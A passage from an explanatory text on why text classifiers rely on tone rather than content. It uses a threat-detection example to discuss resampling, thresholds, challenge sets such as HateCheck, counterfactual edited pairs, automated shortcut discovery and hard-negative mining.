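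A more elaborate method, SMOTE, creates artificial examples at points between existing ones. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, by Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), reviews the method and its variants. They conclude that independent studies find smaller gains once developers use a strong model and tune the threshold. They also estimate that 37% of published applications resample the whole dataset before setting aside the test set. This can artificially raise the rare label's prevalence in the test set, which inflates the classifier's measured precision.

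Both of those studies used tables of numbers, but fine-tuned text classifiers show a similar pattern. In *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) trained BERT to assign 103 topics to news stories. The F1 averaged over topics was 67.8 with ordinary training and 68.7 with either oversampling or a uniform weight on positive examples. Giving rarer topics larger weights lowered it to 67.2. On rare topics, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies grew from 8.3 percentage points to between 9.6 and 20.4.

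In *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026), a class weight of 1.6 raised BERT's recall on sensitive documents from 86.7% to 90.3% but lowered its precision from 92.2% to 89.0%. Accuracy barely changed. Lowering the classification threshold would probably have a similar effect.

Neither method weakens the link between anger and threats. After oversampling, anger is still 18 times as common among threats as among non-threats. Hackstein and Bender argue that giving positives more weight can improve a classifier without removing its shortcut.

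Heavy weights can also cause overfitting, where a model memorizes particular training examples. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT to detect toxic comments, using data where toxic comments mentioned groups such as women or Muslims more often than harmless ones did. They measured accuracy on the combination of label and group mention that the model classified least accurately. With oversampling or class weights, this accuracy collapsed during long training and ended no better than without balancing. They think the model memorized the few toxic comments that mentioned no group, because it saw them so often. The equivalent texts in the company's data are the calm threats. Stopping training earlier appeared to reduce the problem.

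Class weights may also lose their effect as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that weights influence a deep network early in training but matter less and less once it can separate the training examples. Meher's fine-tuned ModernBERT was trained with a weight of 278 on each hijacking and still missed about three quarters of the hijackings in the test set.

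The opposite approach is to discard common examples until the classes are equal, which can delete the most useful negatives. If the company labeled all 100,000 messages and kept only 200 random non-threats to match its 200 threats, about ten of those non-threats would be angry, and some 4,980 other angry non-threats would be lost. LaBonte and colleagues saw this happen with bird pictures, where discarding land birds left very few that appeared over water. Discarding examples worked better with celebrity portraits, where the larger class had no such small group.

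### Why a higher threshold may not help

Raising the threshold seems the obvious response to too many false alarms. Whether it works depends on which messages drop out. The precision formula can also be written as odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{R}{F}$$

Raising the threshold lowers both $R$ and $F$, so it improves precision only if it removes a larger share of the false alarms than of the detected threats.

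Suppose the 1,996 angry non-threats that the first classifier flags have the same spread of scores as the 180 threats it catches. Raising the threshold enough to remove half of those threats also removes half of the angry non-threats, leaving 90 threats and 998 angry non-threats. Even if every calm false alarm disappears, precision is only 8.3%, and recall has fallen to 45%. An even higher threshold would reduce recall more but leave precision at about 8.3%.

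If the threats tend to score higher than the angry non-threats, a higher threshold raises precision. One that kept 120 threats and 499 angry non-threats would give a precision of 19%. But the scores can differ in this way only if the classifier has learned to respond to something besides anger, such as the writer's intentions, and changing the threshold can't teach it to do that.

To reach 50% precision at 90% recall, the classifier needs an overall false positive rate of about 0.18%. Calm messages account for 0.095 percentage points of that, so the classifier could flag at most 1.7% of angry non-threats, compared with the 40% it flags now.

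### When one flag marks a whole conversation

A false positive rate for single messages can understate the problem if one flagged message is enough to flag a whole conversation. If each harmless message has an independent chance $f$ of setting off a false alarm, the chance of at least one in $n$ messages is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With the first classifier's rate of 2.1%, this is 19% for ten messages and 65% for 50.

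Mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a person who is angry in one message is often still angry in the next. Suppose instead that 5% of harmless conversations are angry throughout and the rest are calm. The classifier then flags about 6% of harmless ten-message conversations instead of 19%. But if its mistakes within an angry conversation are independent, it flags more than 99% of the angry ones. Clustering therefore reduces the number of harmless conversations flagged but concentrates the false alarms on people who stay angry.

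Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) encountered this effect in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They used prompted language models, not fine-tuned classifiers, to detect emotional cues such as seeking support or expressing affection. In a four-week trial with 981 participants, they generally counted a cue as present in a conversation if any one message or exchange triggered the classifier. They warn that this biases long conversations toward false positives.

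Their correction asks how often a random sample of $K$ messages from the conversation would include at least one flagged message. For a conversation with $N$ messages, $m$ of them flagged, the adjusted score is

$$1-\frac{\binom{N-m}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

With $K = 10$, a 40-message conversation with one flag scores 0.25 instead of 1. Conversations shorter than $K$ keep their original score of 0 or 1.

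After the adjustment, the participants who used ChatGPT most scored relatively lower, although the overall pattern across levels of use stayed similar. Phang and colleagues attribute the drop to these participants' longer conversations. They didn't measure how many flags were false, and longer conversations also have more room for genuine emotional cues, so we can't tell from the drop how large the bias is. Their main results use the unadjusted scores.

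### Whether the people behind false alarms are at risk

Some researchers object to treating every false positive as a mistake. A person whom a classifier wrongly identifies as having attempted suicide may still be in serious trouble. Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023) called such cases "true alarms" in *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?* and tested the idea with a survey of Norwegian adolescents.

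Haghish and colleagues trained a model on questionnaire answers from 1992, covering subjects such as depression, loneliness, school and family, to identify respondents who reported ever having attempted suicide. Of all respondents, 8.4% did. The researchers then compared flagged and unflagged test respondents who had reported no attempt. At a threshold with a false positive rate of 40%, the flagged group was 2.96 times as likely as the unflagged group to report a first suicide attempt two years later. At a stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of 2.5%, it was 7.22 times as likely.

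That is good evidence that these false positives carried information about risk. But it is a relative risk, so it doesn't show what share of the flagged adolescents later attempted suicide. The study also measured the outcome with a single question about whether a person had ever made an attempt. Some respondents may have concealed an earlier attempt in 1992 and disclosed it in 1994, in which case the model had flagged them correctly. Haghish and colleagues call for other researchers to repeat the study.

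The model used survey data, not text, and the argument depends on conditions that a tone-based text classifier may not meet. Haghish and colleagues say that the predictors must have a lasting causal influence on the outcome, the model must be accurate, and the false positive rate must be low. Depression and loneliness can last for years and may contribute to a suicide attempt, whereas anger over a late delivery may be gone by the next day.

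The company's first classifier appears to meet the last condition because its overall false positive rate is 2.1%. But its false positive rate among angry non-threats, which account for nearly all its false alarms, is 40%. Angry customers might be more likely than calm ones to make a threat later, but the company would have to track flagged customers to find out.

The argument is stronger for posts that express distress. The low-risk user whom Yang and colleagues' model rated as high-risk might well have welcomed an offer of help. But the argument fails when the writer isn't describing their own distress, as in an awareness campaign, a song lyric or a message comforting someone else.

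The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the flag leads to. An unnecessary offer of support usually does little harm, but forced hospitalization or a police visit can do a great deal. A false alarm for threats can mean accusing someone of a threat they didn't make, and the accusation would still be false even if that person were more likely to make threats in the future.

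## Testing whether a classifier relies on tone

The simplest test needs only messages that people have labeled for both tone and threat. The company sorts them into the four cells and calculates how often its classifier flags a message in each. Suppose the classifier that catches 90% of threats gives these results:

| | Angry | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Threats flagged | 95% | 45% |
| Non-threats flagged | 40% | 0.1% |

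The texts in each row have the same label and differ only in tone, so a large difference between the percentages in a row suggests that the classifier relies on tone. The texts in the angry column all have the same tone, so the difference between 95% and 40% shows that the classifier has also learned something about content.

An ordinary held-out set hides this pattern. Overall accuracy is 97.9% because calm non-threats make up most of the messages, and calculating the rates by cell doesn't help much if the set contains only two calm threats. The company therefore has to find or write extra messages for the rare cells. This doesn't distort the rates within each cell, as long as the extra messages resemble those the classifier will receive.

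A hundred messages per cell is enough to find a serious fault. With 100 angry non-threats, a measured rate of 40% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A sample of this size can distinguish 40% from 4%, but not 4% from the 1.7% that the company would need for a precision of 50%.

### Challenge sets

A challenge set is a collection of test texts that developers write or select to expose a particular weakness. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HATECHECK*, the best-known one for hate speech. They interviewed 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate, reviewed earlier research, and wrote 3,728 short texts in 29 groups. Eighteen groups contain different kinds of hate, and the other 11 contain harmless texts that share words or phrasing with the hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" compared with "I hate immigrants". Five people checked the label of each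 text.

They tested two BERT models, fine-tuned on different collections of tweets, and two commercial products, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of texts that each classified correctly.

| Kind of text | Example | Hateful? | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative description | "[Group] are disgusting" | Yes | 88.6 | 84.3 | 95.7 | 0.0 |
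| Implicit insult | "[Group] belong in a zoo" | Yes | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Objection to hate | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting" | No | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Neutral mention | "I live with two [group]" | No | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Dislike of an object | "I really can't stand cauliflower" | No | 87.7 | 84.6 | 95.4 | 100.0 |
| Harmless swearing | "F\*cking hell, what a day" | No | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

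BERT 1, BERT 2 and Perspective recognized most of the very negative descriptions but also flagged most of the objections to them. SiftNinja seems to handle objections best only because it flagged almost nothing. It was the only product that missed every text in the first two rows, yet a developer who tested only harmless texts would have chosen it.

The other rows help identify the cause. None of the four models had much trouble with swearing or with dislike of cauliflower, so an angry or negative tone alone was not enough to make them flag a text. BERT 1 flagged about 79% of neutral mentions of a group, which suggests that the group's name was often enough. Perspective accepted most neutral mentions but few objections, so it probably responded to a group's name together with a hostile word. A challenge set for threats needs similar variety. If the classifier flags "I could kill for a coffee"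 but accepts a furious complaint without violent words, it is relying on vocabulary rather than anger.

Newer models do much better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four large language models on the HateCheck texts, using prompts without fine-tuning. All four had a balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless texts, above 95%. But one model wrongly flagged 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate to condemn it. Its explanations often described the words as quoted but still treated them as objectionable.

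All four models made the same mistake on 26 texts. Wang and Song would expect only 2.7 such texts if the models' errors were independent. Most of the 26 were abuse of individuals, such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck labels as not hateful because the target isn't a protected group. The models may have responded to the hostile tone, or they may have used a broader definition of hate than HateCheck does. Before blaming tone for an error, a developer should check that the model and the test use the same definition.

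Passing a challenge set is weaker evidence than failing one. Röttger and colleagues point out that a good result rules out only the weakness the texts were designed to expose.

### Measuring false sufficiency

Nejadgholi and colleagues tested whether classifiers treat negative emotion as enough to call a text abusive. They used two sets of HateCheck texts, 140 hateful ones like "[Group] are disgusting" and 140 harmless ones like "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". Every text links a protected group with a strongly negative word, so a classifier has to use the rest of the sentence to tell the two sets apart.

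The test used three publicly available classifiers, all fine-tuned from RoBERTa. Jigsaw was trained on about two million comments from Wikipedia and news sites. Civil Comments was trained on the news comments alone, with an objective that also rewarded fairness between groups. TweetEval was trained on about 12,000 tweets labeled for offensive language.

Because different users need different thresholds, Nejadgholi and colleagues plotted accuracy at every threshold from 0 to 1 and measured the area under the curve. They subtracted this area from 1 to get a score they call False_Suff.

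The score has a simple interpretation when the set contains equal numbers of abusive and harmless texts. At a threshold $t$, accuracy is half the share of abusive texts that score above $t$ plus half the share of harmless texts that don't. Averaging this over all thresholds gives

$$\text{area} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \bar p_{\text{abusive}} - \bar p_{\text{harmless}}\right)$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability of abuse that the classifier gives to each kind of text. It follows that

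$$\text{False\_Suff} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - (\bar p_{\text{abusive}} - \bar p_{\text{harmless}})\right)$$

A classifier scores 0 if it gives every abusive text a probability of 1 and every harmless text a probability of 0. The anger detector gives both angry threats and angry non-threats a probability of 0.9, so it would score 0.5 on them.

TweetEval scored 0.50, so it gave insults and objections to insults about the same probability on average. Civil Comments scored 0.41 and Jigsaw 0.40, so their average probabilities for the two kinds of text differed by only about 0.18 and 0.20. Over a wide range of thresholds, all three flagged most of the harmless texts as well as most of the abusive ones.

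The score depends on more than how well a classifier separates abusive texts from harmless ones. A classifier that gave every abusive text 0.99 and every harmless one 0.79 would score 0.40, although a threshold of 0.9 would separate them perfectly. Nejadgholi and colleagues count this against a classifier because finding the right threshold requires labeled data. A classifier that flagged nothing would also score about 0.5, so developers need to look at the probabilities before concluding that a classifier relies on emotion.

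In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the protected groups with groups such as doctors, teachers and football players, and tested four emotions separately. For each emotion, they wrote five abusive and five harmless templates. One pair for anger was "All [group] are abhorrent" and "[Group] were infuriated by the injustice". The table gives the False_Suff scores.

| Emotion | Jigsaw | Civil Comments | TweetEval |
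|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Fear | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Sadness | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Disgust | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

Jigsaw was best on every emotion. TweetEval was about equally poor on all four, which suggests that it responds to negative words in general. Anger had the highest score for Civil Comments and Jigsaw and tied for the highest for TweetEval, but there were only five templates of each kind, so a few awkward sentences could be the reason.

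Most of these texts describe a group with an emotional word or report what the group feels. The company's problem concerns the writer's own anger, which Nejadgholi and colleagues leave for future work. Their results are therefore good evidence about emotional vocabulary but only indirect evidence about tone.

### What a model represents and what it uses

Writing a challenge set takes work, so Nejadgholi and colleagues also tested a method that needs only a list of emotional words and no labeled texts about the concept. It uses a concept activation vector, a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to a concept.

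To find the direction, they put words for anger and disgust into the template "[Group] are [word]" and collected random tweets for comparison. They ran both kinds of text through the classifier, took the summary vector for each, and trained a linear classifier to separate them. The vector perpendicular to its boundary, $v$, points from ordinary tweets toward negative descriptions. They then took 2,000 other tweets and calculated how much the score for abuse would change if each tweet's summary vector moved slightly in that direction:

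$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v$$

Here $f(x)$ is the summary vector and $h$ is the part of the classifier that converts it into a score.

The direction score is the share of tweets for which $S$ is positive. The magnitude score is the sum of the positive values of $S$ divided by the number of tweets. The researchers repeated the procedure with different samples and compared the results with directions made from random tweets.

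| Classifier | Direction score (random) | Magnitude score (random) | False_Suff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.67 (0.5) | 0.05 (0.00) | 0.41 |
| Jigsaw | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.04 (0.05) | 0.40 |
| TweetEval | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.15 (0.01) | 0.50 |

Moving any tweet toward negative descriptions raised the abuse score in both the Jigsaw and TweetEval classifiers. The increase was large in TweetEval but no larger than for random directions in Jigsaw. Separate tests of disgust, anger, sadness and fear gave the same result. Jigsaw had direction scores of 0.91 to 0.98, magnitude scores that did not differ significantly from random, and the lowest False_Suff. It had learned that negative emotion is a sign of abuse, but gave the rest of the sentence more weight than TweetEval did.

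That is roughly what a developer should want. A threat classifier that gave anger exactly the right weight would also have a direction score near 1, so a high direction score is not a fault. In the earlier example with two inputs, the tone score would be 1 for any positive weight on tone, whether 0.3 or 0.001.

Both methods rank TweetEval as the worst of the three. Their results for the other two are less consistent. Civil Comments had a significant magnitude score and Jigsaw did not, but their False_Suff scores on the HateCheck texts were nearly equal. Nejadgholi and colleagues say developers should use these scores only to compare classifiers, not to decide whether one is acceptable.

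Jigsaw's results show why it is important to keep three claims apart:

- **Tone correlates with the label.** This is a fact about the data, and counting the messages in each cell is enough to establish it.
- **The model represents tone.** If a probe can recover tone from the model's internal vectors, the information is there. Probes don't show whether the model uses it.
- **The model's decisions depend on tone.** To establish this, a developer has to change the tone, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes.

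A pretrained model already represents sentiment before fine-tuning, so finding a representation of tone in a threat classifier is very little evidence that the classifier relies on tone. Concept activation vectors provide some evidence of reliance because they measure a change in the output. But they change an internal vector instead of a text, and the altered vector may not correspond to any real message.

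Error rates for the four cells don't prove that the classifier relies on tone either. Angry messages may be longer than calm ones, contain more typos, or use "you" more often, and the classifier could be responding to any of these. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, describe the same problem in reward models, which score language models' answers. If negative answers in the test data have more typos than positive ones, comparing the two groups' average scores can suggest that sentiment has a large effect even when the reward model ignores it.

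### Edited pairs

The more direct test is to edit a message and compare the scores before and after. The company needs one kind of edit that changes only the tone and another that changes only the defining content. The next table gives invented log-odds for four versions of a message. The angry versions add "you useless idiots" after "work".

| Message | Angry | Calm | Effect of tone |
|---|---|---|---|
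| "I know when you leave work, and I will be there" | 2.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 nats |
| "I know when you leave work, and I will call before then" | 0.5 | −3.0 | 3.5 nats |
| Effect of content | 1.5 nats | 1.5 nats | |

Changing the tone moves the score by 3.5 nats and changing the content moves it by 1.5, so the classifier relies on tone more than on content. At a threshold of 50%, or 0 nats, it flags the angry promise to call and misses the calm threat. A good classifier's score would depend heavily on content and almost not at all on tone, because the wording of these messages leaves little doubt about the writer's intent.

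Neither edit is enough by itself. A classifier that gave every message the same score would pass the tone test. *DECK*, by Novikova and Shkaruta (2022), a set of 23 tests for depression classifiers, has the same gap. Seventeen of the tests add a sentence to a text, such as "I feel tired all the time". A model fails if its confidence then moves in the wrong direction by more than 0.1, so a model that ignored the added sentence would pass.

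Even by this lenient standard, the three types of model they tested passed only 56% to 70% of the tests about suicidal thoughts, on average. Results on the 17 tests barely correlated with standard performance measures (0.016), so ordinary scores would not have revealed the problem. Some of the failures are debatable, though. One test adds "I never think about killing myself" to the text and counts it as an error if the model becomes more confident that the writer is depressed, but a human reader might also become more worried.

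Edited pairs can expose faults in models that otherwise do very well. Wang and Song used 421 HateCheck templates, each with versions that differ only in the group they mention. One of their models, Hy4 Preview, had a balanced accuracy of 95.9%. It labeled "I have so much disdain for these trans people" as hateful but treated the same sentence about women as a personal dislike. Across the hateful templates, it missed statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups.

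They also found that the share of pairs in which a model classified both texts correctly was within 0.8 percentage points of what its accuracy on the individual texts would predict. Counting correct pairs therefore adds little information, and the change in score within each pair is more useful.

### When an edit changes more than the tone

Editing a message's tone can accidentally change its correct label. Someone who rewrites "I will break your legs for it" in a calm tone might produce "I am very unhappy about this", which is no longer a threat, so a lower score would be correct. Adding insults to an ambiguous message such as "You'll regret this" can also turn it into a threat.

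Human editors also leave traces of the original. Wang and Song tested their four models on film reviews that crowd workers had minimally edited to reverse the opinion. The models were 78% to 90% accurate on reviews edited from negative to positive, compared with 94% to 98% on the other reviews. All four misclassified the same 6.8% of these edited reviews, and the models' explanations often mentioned leftover negativity or sarcasm. Some of the edits had probably not fully changed the opinion, in which case the models' answers were reasonable.

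Language models asked to change only the tone of a text also change other things. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, nearly always corrected typos when they asked it to change only the sentiment. Comparing the original with the rewrite would then measure the combined effect of sentiment and spelling.

Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. For an angry message $x$, the company would have a model write a calm version and then rewrite that version in an angry tone. The effect of tone is the difference between the two rewrites:

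$$s\big(\text{angry}(\text{calm}(x))\big) - s\big(\text{calm}(x)\big)$$

where $s$ is the classifier's score. Both versions now have corrected spelling, so the correction cancels out.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average under two conditions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effects of everything else. Sentiment and spelling may satisfy both. Tone and threats probably violate the first. A model asked for a calm version is likely to soften a threat, a model asked for an angry version may add one, and rewriting twice doesn't cancel out these changes.

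A company should therefore check the edits. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes useful safeguards for edits that change the gender of the person in a text. The editing model can mark an edit as impossible. A second model judges each rewrite, and automatic checks then confirm, among other things, that the gender markers match the request and that the length is between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original. The option to mark an edit as impossible would be especially useful for tone, since some messages have no calm version with the same meaning.

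### Finding shortcuts automatically

All these tests assume that the developer already suspects a particular cue. UNMASK, the system of Ravuru and Srivastava, finds candidates by itself and then checks whether the classifier depends on them. Its discovery and testing stages work as follows:

1. **Propose patterns.** GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as whether the text contains "never", "no" or "not".
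2. **Filter them statistically.** A second model checks that the code matches the description, and the system removes duplicates. It then tests whether each pattern is associated with a label, first on 70% of the examples and again on the remaining 30%. For MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, this reduced 625 suggestions to ten.
3. **Screen the classifier.** A pattern goes forward only if, on examples where its usual label is wrong, the classifier still gives that label more often than when the pattern is absent.
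4. **Edit the pattern out.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B, a model from a different developer, labels the new text without seeing the intended answer. If an edit fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.
5. **Measure the change.** The system compares the classifier's probability for the usual label before and after each edit. The classifier counts as dependent on the pattern if the average fall is more than 3 percentage points and statistically significant.

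This test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Removing an overlap of more than two words between the sentences lowered BERT's probability for "follows" by 15 points on average, and removing negation lowered its probability for "contradicts" by about 8 points. Three patterns affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both models learned from the same data.

The test did not confirm that either model uses the pattern most strongly tied to a label, a combination such as "always" in the first sentence and "never" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that the models don't use it. But the test had only 27 edited pairs, and the average fall of 7.4 points was about as large as for some confirmed patterns, so a test with more pairs might have confirmed this one too.

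A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and judged that 94 kept the correct label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. Accidental label changes could account for some of the smaller effects. If a tenth of the edits changed the label, and each moved the model's probability from 1 to 0, the average would fall by ten points even if the model ignored the pattern. But for the three patterns that only BERT used, the same edits changed RoBERTa's average by less than 3 points. Accidental label changes would probably have affected both models, so they are unlikely to explain BERT's response.

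On film reviews, the system found many words that correlated with the label, such as "terrible" and "brilliant", but the editing test confirmed none of the five patterns it could test in one collection and none of the eight in another. The average change was less than one point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect, so they are not a shortcut.

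The change may also have been small because the edits had to keep each review's opinion, so a negative review without "terrible" still contained other signs of a negative opinion. The result shows that BERT didn't depend on those particular words, but it might still have depended on negative vocabulary in general.

### Whether code can capture tone

A test that removes only some of a message's emotional words can miss a classifier's reliance on tone. If ten words make a message sound angry and an edit removes two, the message still sounds angry, so the score may hardly change even if the classifier relies heavily on anger.

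UNMASK did find some tone-related patterns in CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity. The table shows how far BERT's predicted probability of toxicity fell after the edits.

| Pattern | Average fall |
|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" or "stupid" | 66.8 points |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 points |
| Interjections and exclamations | 24.3 points |

These figures are upper limits, because an edit usually removed several patterns at once. When the researchers required edits to remove only interjections, the effect on BERT was no longer statistically significant. Insults are also an imperfect example of a shortcut, because they are often part of what makes a comment toxic.

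Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that style can't be written as a fixed rule of this kind, so their system doesn't detect it. Code can count exclamation marks, capital letters and words from a list, but it would miss the rage in Keeman's story about the empty college fund because the story has no angry vocabulary. A classifier might also respond to a mixture of weak signs, such as short sentences, accusations and sarcasm, none of which would pass the statistical filter alone.

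Instead of using code, the company could have people or a language model read each whole message and label it as angry or calm, then screen, edit and measure as before. This check would be less reliable. Even for simple patterns with a definite answer, Qwen3-32B agreed with the code only 93.9% of the time, and tone has no definite answer to compare with.

Checking that each rewrite preserves the original meaning is even more important. Reviewers should see each rewritten message without the original or its label and decide whether it states an intention to harm someone. If their answer differs from the original label, the company should discard the pair. It should also keep messages like "You'll regret this" out of the main test, because their tone can legitimately affect the answer.

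## Adding counterexamples to the training data

A classifier comes to rely on anger because anger predicts the correct label for most of its training messages. The company can change that by adding messages for which anger predicts the wrong label, such as furious complaints that threaten nobody and calmly worded threats. This requires more labeled text, but no new model or training method.

### How one message can change the rule

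The classifier with two inputs, tone and content, shows why this works. Its training set had angry threats at (3, 1) and calm non-threats at (−3, −1), and the maximum-margin rule gave tone a weight of 0.3 and content a weight of 0.1. Suppose the company adds one angry non-threat, (3, −1). Its score has to be −1 or lower, so the weights must now satisfy two conditions:

$$3w_1 + w_2 \geq 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -3w_1 + w_2 \geq 1$$

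Adding the two conditions gives $2w_2 \geq 2$, so the weight on content must be at least 1. If it is exactly 1, the first condition rules out a negative weight on tone and the second rules out a positive one. The smallest weights that work are therefore (0, 1), and tone has no effect on the score.

| Message | In the training set? | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry threat | Yes | +1.0 | +1.0 |
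| Calm threat | No | −0.8 | +1.0 |
| Angry non-threat | Added | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Calm non-threat | Yes | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The classifier now catches the calm threat, although it has never seen one.

But the new rule is harder to learn. The margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training message, shrinks from about 3.2 to 1. It equals 1 divided by the length of the weight vector, so the new rule needs larger weights. Giving an angry threat a score of 5 nats took weights of (1.5, 0.5) under the old rule but takes (0, 5) under the new one, a vector about three times as long. Training that starts from zero and moves in small steps takes longer to reach those weights.

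Early training also favors tone over content. In the company's first training set, the two agree in 900 messages and disagree in 100, so the first updates raise tone's weight 2.4 times as fast as content's. Once the model handles most of the 900 correctly, the 100 counterexamples account for most of the remaining error, and further updates lower tone's weight. With long enough training, tone shifts the score by only about 1.1 nats in either direction, while content's weight keeps growing.

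The result for calm threats depends on how angry the added message is. Most real classifiers also add a constant to the score. With a constant, a counterexample at (3, −1) still produces the weights (0, 1). But if the company adds a milder complaint, at (2, −1), the maximum-margin rule becomes

$$s = 0.4x_1 + 0.8x_2 - 1$$

This rule classifies all three kinds of training message correctly. It also correctly rejects a fully angry non-threat, which scores −0.6, but it misses a calm threat, which scores −1.4. In effect it flags only messages that are both angry and threatening, and no training example is inconsistent with that. So the added complaints should be as angry as the real threats, and the training set should include some calm threats.

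### How many counterexamples a language model needs

A single counterexample forces the weights to change in a classifier with only two inputs. A language model needs more than one counterexample because, with millions of parameters, it can memorize a single message and keep using anger to classify the rest.

The 2026 study of feature strength, which fine-tuned a small language model on pairs of competing features, also tried adding counterexamples labeled by the weaker feature. Their effect depended on how many there were, not on their share of the training set. If that holds for threats, 200 angry non-threats should help about as much among 10,000 training messages as among 1,000, and the company doesn't have to discard ordinary messages to raise the counterexamples' share.

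The compression theory of Marty and colleagues predicts something similar. In the company's first training set, with 100 counterexamples among 1,000 messages, a rule based on intentions saved about 469 bits. With the same 100 among 10,000 messages, it would save about 808 bits, so a smaller share of counterexamples doesn't reduce the saving.

In another experiment from the feature-strength study, the author trained classifiers on three of the four combinations of two features, labeled according to the weaker feature, and tested them on the fourth. For the company, this would mean training on angry threats, calm non-threats and angry non-threats, then testing on calm threats. Across 663 pairs of features, adding the third combination moved nearly every classifier 10 to 20 nats toward the intended feature. The classifiers got the fourth combination right in 69% of cases.

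The third combination generally failed when the competing feature was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended one, and most of these failures involved safety-related features such as lying. It also did very little when the competing feature was a transformation of the whole text, such as replacing letters with digits, but it helped against almost all other competing features.

Angry non-threats alone may therefore teach a model to catch calm threats, but the company can't rely on this, because nobody knows whether a stated intention to harm is as weak a feature as lying. A model that still misses calm threats may have learned to require both anger and a stated intention to harm, just as the classifier with the constant required both of its features.

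### Mining counterexamples from real messages

Angry non-threats are common in real use, and the classifier's own mistakes show where they are. Developers call the practice of collecting these mistakes hard-negative mining. For the company, one round would go like this:

1. Run the current classifier on unlabeled messages from real use and collect the ones it flags, starting with those it is most confident about.
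2. Have people label each message against the written definition of a threat, without seeing the classifier's score.
3. Add the angry non-threats to the training set as negatives and any threats as positives, keeping a particular lookout for calm ones. Leave out messages on which the labelers can't agree.
4. Retrain the model on the old and new messages together, and choose a new threshold.
5. Test it on fresh messages from all four combinations of tone and label, from different senders than the training messages. If it still flags too many angry non-threats, repeat the process.

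Suppose the company does this with the classifier that catches 90% of threats but flags 40% of angry non-threats. It flags 2,271 of 100,000 messages. The table shows what happens when the company labels all the flagged messages and adds them to its larger training set.

| Cell | Training set before | Found among flagged messages | Training set after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry threat | 900 | 171 | 1,071 |
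| Calm threat | 100 | 9 | 109 |
| Angry non-threat | 50 | 1,996 | 2,046 |
| Calm non-threat | 950 | 95 | 1,045 |

Flagging every angry message and nothing else would correctly classify 92.5% of the old training set but only 49.5% of the new one, so the model can no longer do well by relying on anger alone.

Some counterexamples may already be in the labeled data. Once the company has tone labels, it can find them the way Ravuru and Srivastava do when they screen a classifier.

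### Evidence that added negatives help

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known test of this approach, though it dealt with words rather than tone. It studied a classifier for toxic comments that gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The training data consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

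They added 4,620 Wikipedia article passages containing the most affected identity terms, and assumed these were not toxic. For each term, they added enough passages that the share of toxic texts among those containing the term matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 random article passages instead, to check that any improvement didn't come simply from having more data.

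They then tested the models on 77,000 sentences made from templates, half of them toxic, and added up how far the false positive rate for each identity term differed from the overall rate. This total fell 29% with the targeted passages and rose 5% with the random ones. The model's ability to rank ordinary toxic comments above harmless ones barely changed, going from 0.960 to 0.959, where 1 is perfect. The additions made up less than 4% of the training data.

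*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, published in 2019, reports that real comments revealed more bias than template sentences did, and that the improvement was narrow. It appeared mainly in short comments, where Dixon and colleagues had added the most data. Results did not improve for groups for which they had added nothing, such as "black" and "asian". Likewise, a company that adds only furious complaints about late deliveries may find that its classifier still flags furious messages about layoffs.

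Identity terms are also easier to handle than tone because developers can search for them. Mining gets around this difficulty by using the classifier to find examples. Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, tested a related method on two tasks with very rare positives. The tasks were to find duplicate questions on the website Quora, where about 1 in 190,000 of all possible test pairs was a duplicate, and to find sentences that answer a given question.

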